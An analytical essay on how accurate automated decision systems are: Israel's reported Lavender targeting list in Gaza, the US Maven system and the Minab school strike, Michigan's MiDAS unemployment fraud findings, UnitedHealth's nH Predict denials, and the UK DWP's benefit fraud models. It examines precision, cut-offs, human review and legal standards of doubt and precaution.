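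People with lower ratings are presumably more likely to be civilians, so each lowering of the cut-off would have made the list less accurate. Suppose the original cut-off gave 20,000 names, 90% of them correct, and a lower one added 17,000 more, 60% of them correct. The full list would have a precision of 76% and contain 8,800 mistakes, rather than the 3,700 expected at 90% precision. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the reported ones, since nobody has said which cut-off was in force when the staff drew the sample. Running out of targets was also not a good reason to lower the cut-off. By the rule for choosing a cut-off, an institution should lower it if a missed case becomes more harmful or a wrongful flag less harmful, and a shortage of targets changes neither.

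It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza as well as fighting there, and employed police officers and ministry officials. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers in the training data. He objected that Lavender would pick out other civilians who communicated in similar ways. B. confirmed that when the army defined an operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag civil defence staff and police.

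If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification. Abraham first describes the 90% as accuracy about affiliation with Hamas, and later as the share who belonged to its military wing. These can differ a lot. For example, if one in nine of the people counted as correct had a civilian job with Hamas, only 80% of those flagged were fighters.

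The army could attack the wrong person even when Lavender had flagged the right one. It traced targets through their phones, and Gazans changed phones constantly during the war, losing them or giving them to a friend or a wife. According to B., the army would bomb a target's son, older brother or "just a random man" who now had the phone, and this accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. An analyst who checks the files to see whether a named man belongs to Hamas would not necessarily notice that the man's brother is carrying his phone.

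The army then used another program, Where's Daddy?, to find the target at home. It sent an alert when he entered his family's house, but hours could pass before the strike. In one case a source described, the target was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m., he and his family had moved elsewhere, but two other families with children were inside.

These errors compound. If the classification, the phone and the location were each independently right 90% of the time, only 73% of strikes would hit a militant. The army's sample apparently tested only the classification.

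None of the officers gave an error rate for analysts working by hand, so it is unclear whether Lavender's reported 10% was better or worse. Comparing error rates would also leave out the number of strikes. Analysts could not have built cases against 37,000 people by hand in a few weeks. Without Lavender, many of those people would not have been on any list, so for them the alternative to a 10% chance of a wrongful attack was no attack.

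### The twenty-second check

The sources said that before the army bombed the home of a supposed junior militant, an officer checked only that the target was a man. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a female target probably meant the machine had made a mistake. B., who said he had "zero added value as a human", spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked dozens a day, often judging the target's sex by the sound of a voice.

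That test catches the error when a militant has given his phone to his wife, but not when he has given it to his brother. Its sensitivity was zero for civilian men, and Lavender sometimes flagged policemen, civil defence workers, militants' male cousins, and men who happened to share a militant's name and nickname. One source said Lavender also marked some minors, and a voice does not reliably distinguish a 16-year-old boy from a man. Reviewers can be too ready to agree with a machine even when they have a full file, and these officers had almost no information that could have given them grounds to disagree.

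The number of women the check found was potentially useful. Each was a known error, and if phones passed to civilian men about as often as to women, the count would give a rough idea of how many civilian men the check was missing. A rise in the count would have been a warning that the 90% figure no longer held. None of the sources mentioned anyone keeping this count.

Sources said the army also stopped checking the results of strikes on junior suspects, to save time. In previous wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike on a person whether the target was dead and how many civilians had also died, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Without these checks, the army had only one measurement of Lavender's accuracy, from about two weeks into the war, and no way to know whether later strikes matched it.

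Mistaken identity was a small part of the harm that the army reportedly accepted. Two sources said that in the first weeks officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior militant. One officer gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Ten such strikes at 90% accuracy would kill nine militants, one misidentified man and 100 other people, so about 8% of the dead would be militants. Perfect accuracy would raise that share only to 9%. A more accurate classifier would have barely changed the number of civilians killed per strike, though it could have spared whole families of misidentified men.

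### The denial and the officers' defence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects almost all of this account. In its reply to The Guardian, the IDF denied using AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. In a longer statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that helps analysts cross-reference existing intelligence. Under the army's rules, an analyst must assess each person independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result, and a commander decides whether to strike. A person's presence in the database can't be the sole basis for an attack. The statement contains no accuracy figure.

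Some of this is hard to reconcile with the army's earlier statements. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, who described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by comparing them with lists of known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. He was describing a classifier with a cut-off, which is more than a database. He also insisted that people made the final decisions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) noted that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale.

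The officers' testimony also has limits. All six are anonymous, and The Guardian relied on Abraham's interviews with them, so the two articles don't independently confirm each other. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the accounts. The officers also disagree about the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. If so, it was nearly over when the army gave its approval, and far fewer than 37,000 people were attacked based on Lavender's output. B. spoke of "thousands". The figure of 3,700 is thus an estimate of wrong names on a list, and nobody outside the army knows how many of those people it bombed.

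Still, the officers' account seems more believable than the denial on the central point. The officers gave specific details that reflect badly on themselves. Much of the denial describes what the rules require, but officers under pressure could spend 20 seconds on a review even if the rules require a full one.

Some of the officers defended the practice. One said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and that even an officer who was unsure about a particular target knew that "statistically it's fine". Another argued that it made sense to spend an analyst's time on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the machine's margin of error. B. said that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier", and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before.

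B.'s argument deserves more credit than it usually gets. Grief and anger do affect judgement, and a human error rate isn't better than a machine's just because nobody has measured it. But the people who trained Lavender, decided who counted as an operative and lowered the cut-off were working in the same army in the same weeks, and Lavender applied their decisions consistently without correcting them.

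### Doubt and precaution in the law of targeting

The main legal rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is not a civilian. When there is doubt, Article 50 requires them to presume that a person is a civilian. Israel and the United States have not ratified the treaty, but both accept much of its content as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

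Neither article contains a number. Taken literally, the rule on doubt would forbid nearly every attack on a person out of uniform, since some doubt almost always remains. Governments and courts have read it less strictly. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only if substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker, given what he knew, could reasonably have believed that the person was a combatant.

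The law requires reasonable belief rather than certainty, so it already tolerates some mistakes. A defender of the statistical standard can argue that a tested accuracy of 90% may be better grounds for belief than most soldiers have when they open fire. The law also judges an attack by the information available beforehand. The IDF makes this point about civilian deaths in its reply to The Guardian, and it also applies to mistakes about a target's identity.

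The main objection is that the duty to verify applies to each target. An officer can't learn from a list's average accuracy whether a particular man gave his phone away last week, and he must try to find out if he feasibly can, even if the list is 99% accurate. Much therefore depends on what was feasible. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. That is slow for an army at war but hardly impossible, and these men were at home with their families, so officers often had time to wait. The army could answer that a militant asleep at home on Monday may be fighting on Tuesday. That might justify a short check in some cases, but it doesn't seem to justify one that cannot distinguish a civilian man from a militant.

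A list that is 90% accurate on average might also include some men who are almost certainly fighters and others who are only slightly more likely than not to be. Lavender rated people from 1 to 100, so the army had at least a rough way to tell these groups apart. It could have examined the men near the cut-off more closely, since the rule on doubt matters most for them.

Lawyers also disagree about who counts as a fighter. The IDF holds that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. Guidance issued by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 2009 limits membership to people whose continuing function is to take part in combat, so a recruiter or bookkeeper for Hamas's military wing remains a civilian. Lavender's measured accuracy on the same sample could therefore be 90% under one definition and well below that under the other. A test of mere "affiliation with Hamas"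 is too broad under either.

There is a similar argument about the fixed allowance for bystanders. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that an army can't set a tolerable number of deaths for a whole category of targets and assume that each strike will be lawful. The IDF agrees with her about the law, and says in its statement that its procedures require an assessment of each strike and do not permit strikes by category.

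The army officially denies having had a statistical standard. The officers who say they used one defend it, but what they describe violated the army's published rules. An average error rate can reasonably form part of an officer's grounds for belief, but it is a poor substitute for checks he had the time and means to make.

### The database of dead fighters

In August 2025, a second leak seemed to offer a way to check the results. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian, reported figures from a classified database in which Israeli military intelligence tracks militants by name. In May 2025, the database held 47,653 names from the two groups' military wings. The army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them (7,330 certainly and 1,570 probably). By then, Gaza's Health Ministry had counted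 about 53,000 dead. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

The army did not dispute the figures at first. Three weeks later, when The Guardian asked about the same data, the army said it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without explaining how.

The 83% is the civilian share of the dead, not a measure of Lavender's errors. The article does not mention Lavender, and the dead include people killed by ground troops and in strikes that did not involve it. Most importantly, the total includes bystanders. If an army used a flawless classifier but killed five bystanders with every militant, civilians would still be 83% of the dead.

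The 8,900 figure is also probably too low as a count of dead militants, as sources told +972 Magazine, because the database leaves out those the army could not identify by name. The sources considered the database far more reliable than the army's earlier totals, which had relied on commanders' reports. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death", said an intelligence source who had accompanied troops. The army's reports of whom it killed are therefore a doubtful basis for measuring a targeting system's accuracy.

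The list of names could be more useful than the death count. The sources said the army based it on internal documents acquired from Hamas and Islamic Jihad, though the journalists could not verify the documents. If they are genuine and Lavender was not trained on them, they would be a better reference standard than an analyst's opinion. The army could count how many of the 37,000 people Lavender once flagged are on the list, but no such comparison is public. If 33,300 of those people were on the list, Lavender's precision would be 90%, and it would have found about 70% of the names.

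### Maven and the Minab school

The United States has published even less about the accuracy of its own system. Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to detect people, vehicles and buildings in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources on one display. Senior officials said it helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the Iran campaign that began on 28 February 2026 (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that AI need not be the reason for that pace, although the military credits AI with cutting some tasks from days or hours to seconds.

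The few public accuracy figures are old and incomplete. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and building types a week into the first combat trials. In Manson's less favourable account of the early trials in Somalia, the algorithms flickered on and off as they assessed each frame of video, and analysts soon stopped using them. An algorithm later won over some sceptics by spotting someone hiding in bushes whom no human had seen, but Manson said the technology stayed "extremely shonky for years after that".

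Bloomberg's figures, repeated by Nordot, are more specific. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. The figures include a human comparison, which the reports on Lavender lack, and the drop in snow is a clear case of population shift. But they leave out how often Maven mistakes something else for a tank, so they can't be used to calculate precision.

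The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image analysis in 2023, may well have better figures. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that would "meet or exceed human" performance as one of Maven's objectives but doesn't state how close Maven has come. According to MeriTalk, the agency has written formal evaluation criteria and accredited one Maven model. No accuracy figure for the version used in Iran appears to be public.

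There is also no good evidence on whether Maven has made strikes safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found none. One case it describes is the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and a helicopter attack on it killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was about who was in it. The rise in civilian deaths is weak evidence against Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes Maven aided is classified, and the US had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Maven arrived there.

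On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile hit a primary school in Minab, in the strike that drew the most attention to Maven. Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 adults. The military reportedly believed it was attacking an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on the site were out of date. Investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, according to a New York Times report in the Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. GZERO Media objected that people were blaming AI without evidence that anyone had used it for this target.

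According to CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and people ignored them for "expediency". It is unclear whether that platform was part of Maven. Better image recognition might not have helped, since the reported mistake concerned what the building was used for. Speed may have mattered more. At 1,000 targets a day, a database with 99.9% of its entries up to date would still supply about one wrong target on the first day, unless someone checked.

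Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, a legal duty also at issue in Gaza. Military Times reported that members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target. In a CNN story carried by KEYT, an official said that investigators had submitted their findings to US Central Command in April and that the failures went back years. The Associated Press (2026) reported that by July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. The findings were still unpublished in late November.

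## Michigan's unmeasured errors in unemployment fraud

In October 2013 Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to run its unemployment insurance. For almost two years the state used it to accuse people of fraud and collect penalties from them, often with no employee deciding the case. The state did not measure the error rate of the fully automated accusations until after it had stopped making them. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong.

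### From a mismatch to a penalty

MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, claimants who had opted for email had ten days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had knowingly lied to get benefits. Answering didn't always help, because some multiple-choice options led to the same finding even when the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional. MiDAS had no means of assessing intent, which a finding of fraud requires.

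The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS could seize their tax refunds, and if those didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of their wages.

Many people missed both deadlines because the messages went to an old address or to an online account they had stopped using. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits in the first half of 2013. A former employer objected that she had quit voluntarily, and in May 2014 a questionnaire appeared in her account. She didn't answer it, and later admitted that she had been deleting the agency's emails. A year after the questionnaire appeared, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. It reversed the fraud finding in 2017.

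Some of the mismatches were artefacts of how the agency handled data. When the agency had no week-by-week earnings, it spread a worker's total pay evenly over the whole period. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks and was then out of work for six would appear to have earned $500 a week for all twelve weeks, and so to have claimed benefits while working. One plaintiff, Khadija Cole, pointed to a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 a week for three months. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records the Detroit Free Press obtained also show a fault in importing data, so MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

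MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules, and used no machine learning. The agency wrote the rules and a software company, FAST Enterprises, programmed them. The court called the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When FAST and the project's consultants argued that automated judgement was a "myth" because the software used no AI, the court replied that they had missed the point.

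The court was right, and its reasoning also applies to deployment. MiDAS sorted claimants into two categories and put some of them in the wrong one, even though it gave no scores and had no numerical cut-off. Some settings in its rules also worked like a cut-off. A ten-day deadline, for example, catches more honest people than a sixty-day one. Before switching on such a system, whether a programmer wrote its rules or a computer learned them, an agency needs to know how many of the people the system accuses will be innocent and decide how many wrongful accusations are acceptable.

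### What the state checked

Michigan doesn't seem to have tested how often its fraud findings were correct or set a limit on false accusations. Neither step appears in the court's description of the project or in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), which covers the state auditor's review of MiDAS. Michigan could have run a test that didn't come up in a lawsuit or a news report, but the officials' testimony suggests that they were measuring other things.

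The manager who led the project said that the consulting firm CSG Government Solutions mainly kept the work on schedule and on budget, and made sure that MiDAS did what the agency had asked for. Sharon Moffet-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that apart from "a hiccup here or there", MiDAS "did what we thought it was to do". Software can do what an agency asked for even when the rules it follows are wrong. In the court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the closest thing to an accuracy check is an inquiry by two officials, who concluded that the agency did not tend to treat every overpayment as fraud.

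CSG had recommended to the agency that MiDAS only propose decisions and that an examiner review each one. But the tender that CSG helped write asked for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because it seemed "too punitive" on claimants. In effect, CSG was advising the agency to tolerate more false positives, and nobody estimated how many more. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice went "unheeded".

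Claimants also bore most of the cost of a mistake. MIRS News Service reported that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. Some of that money surely came from people who had committed fraud. But an unchallenged false accusation brought in money just as a correct one did, so no one could have detected the errors from the accounts.

Moffet-Massey shut off the automated findings in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was treating problems like late filing as fraud. That November the US Department of Labor concluded that fully automated findings had violated federal rules, which require a complete investigation and a chance to rebut the allegation before any finding is made. Under those rules, MiDAS could not lawfully have made the final decision even if it had been very accurate.

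### What the 93% measures

MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The agency first re-examined the 22,427 that the computer had decided alone and found that 20,965 were not fraudulent (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017). It then turned to about 28,000 cases in which, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), staff had played some part. The Associated Press (2017) reported the results for the first half of these. WKAR (2017) reported the total that the agency announced in August 2017 for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed.

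| Cases reviewed | Number | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated (2016) | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Partly automated (by May 2017) | about 14,000 | about 6,200 | 44% |
| All penalties without an appeal (August 2017) | over 62,000 | about 44,000 | about 70% |

The 93% therefore applies only to the fully automated cases, not to all 53,633. The partly automated findings were wrong less often, but still 44% of the time. Staff involvement may explain the difference, or staff may have handled cases with more evidence. One reason staff involvement didn't help more is that employees could decide cases by the same logic trees, which still treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. The 44% is also an interim figure. If the final total includes the fully automated cases, the agency reversed about 23,000 of the other 40,000, or 58%.

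Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system was wrong "93% of the time". This is the share of flags that were wrong, so the precision of the fully automated findings was about 6.5%. It doesn't measure the share of honest claimants that MiDAS wrongly flagged, which also depends on how many honest claimants it didn't flag. The 20,965 false accusations would be a false positive rate of about 2% if a million honest people had claimed benefits during those 22 months, or about 4% if half a million had.

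The findings would have been unacceptable even with a low false positive rate, because MiDAS falsely accused 14 people for every fraud it correctly identified on its own. Under the rule for choosing a cut-off, that is worthwhile only if missing one fraud does at least 14 times as much harm as one false accusation. This is hard to believe when a false accusation could lead to a fourfold penalty and the loss of a tax refund.

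There is some doubt about the reference standard, because a reversal means that the agency no longer stood by its finding of fraud, which doesn't prove that the person made no false statement or owed nothing. Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff, conceded that she had reported the wrong wages but said it was a mistake. She and Cole later signed agreements admitting fraud, but these are weak evidence too, because the state was offering to settle debts of more than $20,000 for about $7,000. Even so, an agency that penalizes people for fraud should be able to show that they committed it, and this agency decided that it couldn't do so in 20,965 cases.

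The plaintiffs in Cahoo's suit also wrongly attributed the 93% figure to a report by the state's Auditor General, and a federal appeals court repeated the error. Their lawyer conceded in 2019 that the state had never produced such a report and that the number came from news articles. Those articles described the agency's own review, so the figure is genuine, but it dates from 2016 and can't show what officials knew while MiDAS was running.

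### Refunds and rulings

In January 2017 the state moved Moffet-Massey to other work, the Associated Press reported. A month later the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to suspend collection on the automated findings and review them. The agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that the agreement codified practices already in place. The reviews led to $20.8 million in refunds, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

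Refunding money taken in error doesn't compensate people for the time they went without it. Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 from Michigan's unemployment agency in December 2014 and protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund the following June. It declared its findings "null and void" in September 2015 and paid him back. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people in his position could seek damages from the state for the loss of property without due process, meaning proper notice and a chance to be heard. The state settled the class action that autumn for $20 million, according to Bridge Michigan.

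In Cahoo's case, the federal district court found that the questionnaires and notices had not adequately told people they were accused of fraud. It also refused to dismiss the claims against FAST and CSG, rejecting FAST's argument that it had only followed the agency's instructions. These rulings were about notice and hearings, and none set an error rate the agency had to meet.

### Errors counted only through appeals

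Before the state's review, the best public evidence about MiDAS's accuracy came from appeals. The audit that FOX 17 described found that judges had upheld the agency in 8% of appealed fraud cases, compared with 21% of other appeals. The remaining 92% included cases that judges had modified or sent back, so not all of them were findings of innocence. The result was still a clear warning, but it came late. By then, the backlog of appeals had already peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, a year and a half after launch.

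Reversed appeals are also the basis of the best-known error rate in American health insurance. A class action filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care for elderly patients in its Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of federal health insurance for older people. The algorithm estimates how much nursing or rehabilitation a patient will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege a 90% error rate because about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed were reversed.

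The reversal rate on appeal establishes little about the overall error rate. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 20 patients appeal, and 18 of them win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the error rate across all denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if the 9,980 unappealed denials were all correct, to 99.98%, if they were all wrong.

The sample of appeals is small, but the bigger problem is that patients decide for themselves whether to appeal, and those with strong cases have more reason to. If the 20 had been a random sample of the denials, 18 errors would put the true error rate between 70% and 97%, which would be damning. But if a wrongly denied patient is nine times as likely to appeal as a rightly denied one, a reversal rate of 90% means that half of all denials were wrong. If the patient is a hundred times as likely to appeal, about 8% were wrong.

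Appeals can also understate the error rate, because someone with an excellent case may be too ill to appeal or may never have received the notice. Appeals also reveal only one kind of error, because nobody appeals against a benefit they should not have received.

Unusually, Michigan reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. It reversed about 70% of them, while judges had declined to uphold 92% of the appealed findings. The comparison is rough because the two groups of cases differed, as did the people judging them. Appeals seem to have overstated Michigan's error rate, but not by much, and a count of successful appeals would have missed roughly 44,000 wrong findings.

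An appeal can also reach the wrong answer. Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the suit against UnitedHealth, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. The company agrees that appeals were filed on his behalf and that his later care was not covered. If errors are measured by counting reversals, his denial counts as correct, which his estate disputes.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, denies nearly all the allegations. The company pleads that it acted lawfully and in good faith, and that some claims must fail because patients did not complete the appeals process. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota has dismissed five of the seven counts and parts of the other two, which concern the insurance contracts. It had not certified a class when the company filed its answer. The court's May *Order Amending Pretrial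 Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification.

A reversed denial counts against nH Predict only if the algorithm influenced the denial, and the two sides still dispute its role. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether the company had designed nH Predict to override doctors' clinical judgement, Law360 reported. Those records may settle how the company used the tool. To find out how often the denials were wrong, independent doctors would have to review a few hundred chosen at random, including ones that nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points.

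## British benefit fraud models in pilot and in use

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has tested its classifiers more carefully than Michigan seems to have tested MiDAS, and it does not let them make the final decision. It ran a pilot before scoring all housing benefit claims. For advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, it checks some requests that its model did not flag. But the housing benefit program did about half as well in use as in its pilot, and DWP has not published how many honest people the advances model flags.

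### Housing benefit reviews

Housing benefit helps people on low incomes pay their rent. Counsel's *Good decision making AI ADM in welfare benefits* describes how DWP gives every recipient a risk score and flags claims for review when the person may be receiving the wrong amount, through fraud or an honest mistake. The score uses age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

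In the pilot, 64% of the flagged claims were incorrect. DWP cited this result to justify scoring every claimant, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). The group then used freedom of information law to obtain the results for 2020 to 2023, when about a third of flagged claims were incorrect. For each incorrect claim, reviewers checked about 0.6 correct ones in the pilot and about two in the later period.

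The Guardian reported that more than 200,000 people had wrongly faced investigation, which implies just over 300,000 flags. At the pilot's rate, about 108,000 of 300,000 reviews would have been needless. The newspaper put the cost of the needless checks at £4.4 million, or roughly £22 each. Finding one incorrect claim therefore costs about £66 in staff time, so the reviews could still be worthwhile for DWP if the typical error is larger. The £22 excludes the time and worry of the person under review.

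Chance cannot explain the drop unless the pilot was tiny. Even if it had covered only 20 claims, 13 of them incorrect, the Wilson interval would run from 43% to 82%. There are several more plausible explanations:

- **DWP may have gone further down the list.** If the pilot covered only the highest scores and DWP later flagged three times as many claims, an error rate of 18% among the additional claims would bring the average down to a third.
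- **Errors may have become rarer.** If a flag was as informative as before, the odds that a claim was incorrect must have fallen by a factor of about 3.6, for example from a base rate of 20% to one of 6.6%. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives no hint of such a fall. Overpayments across all benefits except the State Pension rose from 4.7% of spending in 2019–20 to 7.7% in 2021–22. But that figure measures money rather than claims, and covers much more than housing benefit.
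- **The claimants changed.** Working-age people were moving from housing benefit to Universal Credit, which left a larger share of pensioners, whose incomes tend to be steadier.
- **The reviewers changed.** Staff in a pilot may dig deeper than staff with a monthly quota of files. In that case, some of the 200,000 "correct" claims were really incorrect, and the program did better than it appears.

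I think a longer list and a changed population both probably played some part, but the published totals can't separate their effects. DWP could test the first explanation by publishing the share of incorrect claims at each score. A random sample of unflagged claims would have been even more useful, because a hit rate of one in three is excellent if 5% of all claims are incorrect but worthless if a third are.

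### What the advances model misses

DWP does have a random sample for its other model, which uses machine learning to score requests for Universal Credit advances by their risk of fraud. An advance is a loan against a person's first Universal Credit payment, which usually takes about five weeks to arrive. In 2024–25 DWP paid out 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion, or about £570 each. The model has scored requests since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). If a request scores above the cut-off, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker has looked at it.

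Caseworkers also receive a random selection of requests that the model rated low-risk. Suppose the model scores 100,000 requests and flags 2,000, and caseworkers refuse 400 of those as fraudulent. They also check 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged requests and refuse 66. At that rate, about 6,500 of the unflagged requests are fraudulent, so the model caught 400 of roughly 6,900 frauds, a sensitivity of 6%. Without the random checks, DWP would know only that 20% of the flags were correct.

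The example is invented, but it reproduces the only performance figure DWP has released. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), DWP's fairness assessment, reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as the random sample. DWP builds that sample from equal numbers of high-risk and low-risk requests. An unweighted average of the two halves could not give a ratio above 2, so DWP presumably reweighted them to match the real mix of requests. If so, sensitivity is 2.9 times the share of requests that the model flags.

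DWP keeps that share secret, along with the precision, but other published numbers narrow the possibilities. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from DWP's most senior official to the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, wrote that caseworkers had rejected around 7,000 flagged requests in three years. The model scores almost a million requests a year, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. DWP puts fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million a year, and the top of that range is 7.5% of the money paid. The rest follows from whatever fraud rate one assumes:

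| Fraudulent requests (assumed) | Precision | Honest people flagged per fraud caught | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 33 | 23% |
| 3% | 9% | 10 | 8% |
| 7.5% | 22% | 3.6 | 3% |

These estimates are rough because they treat a share of money as a share of requests and assume that every refusal was right. Still, DWP's figures suggest that the model isn't usually correct when it flags someone. It also doesn't seem to catch most of the fraud, unless well under 1% of requests are fraudulent. DWP runs other checks on advances, so it isn't relying on the model alone.

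Schofield also told the committee that DWP had no formal random enquiry programme to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. This is odd, because a reweighted comparison group would give such an estimate. If 30 of 1,000 unflagged requests were refused, the confidence interval would be 2.1% to 4.3%, much narrower than "£0 to £60 million". Perhaps the sample is too small, or other controls remove too many requests before the model scores them.

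The model's estimated savings are modest, at £4.4 million over three years. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reports this figure from DWP and notes that DWP cannot separate the model's running costs from its other spending on data analysis. Nobody therefore knows whether the model has saved money overall. In the fairness assessment, DWP makes the larger claim that the model "contributed to more than halving" advances fraud. But most of the fall came before the model went live. In a 2020 report, auditors put the fraud at £100–150 million over 18 months, and DWP's estimate for 2021–22 was already down to £20–85 million. The later fall to £0–60 million is within the uncertainty of the estimates, and direct savings of about £1.5 million a year could account for only a small part of it. The model may also deter fraudsters, though DWP has published no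 estimate of that effect.

### Who gets referred

DWP carried out a fairness analysis in early 2024 and at first kept it private, arguing that publication would help fraudsters. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained it under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment.

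The 2025 assessment, which covers April 2024 to March 2025, is much more detailed. For each group, DWP compared how often the model referred people and how often a caseworker then refused the advance. DWP counts a refusal as a correct referral.

| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
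| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

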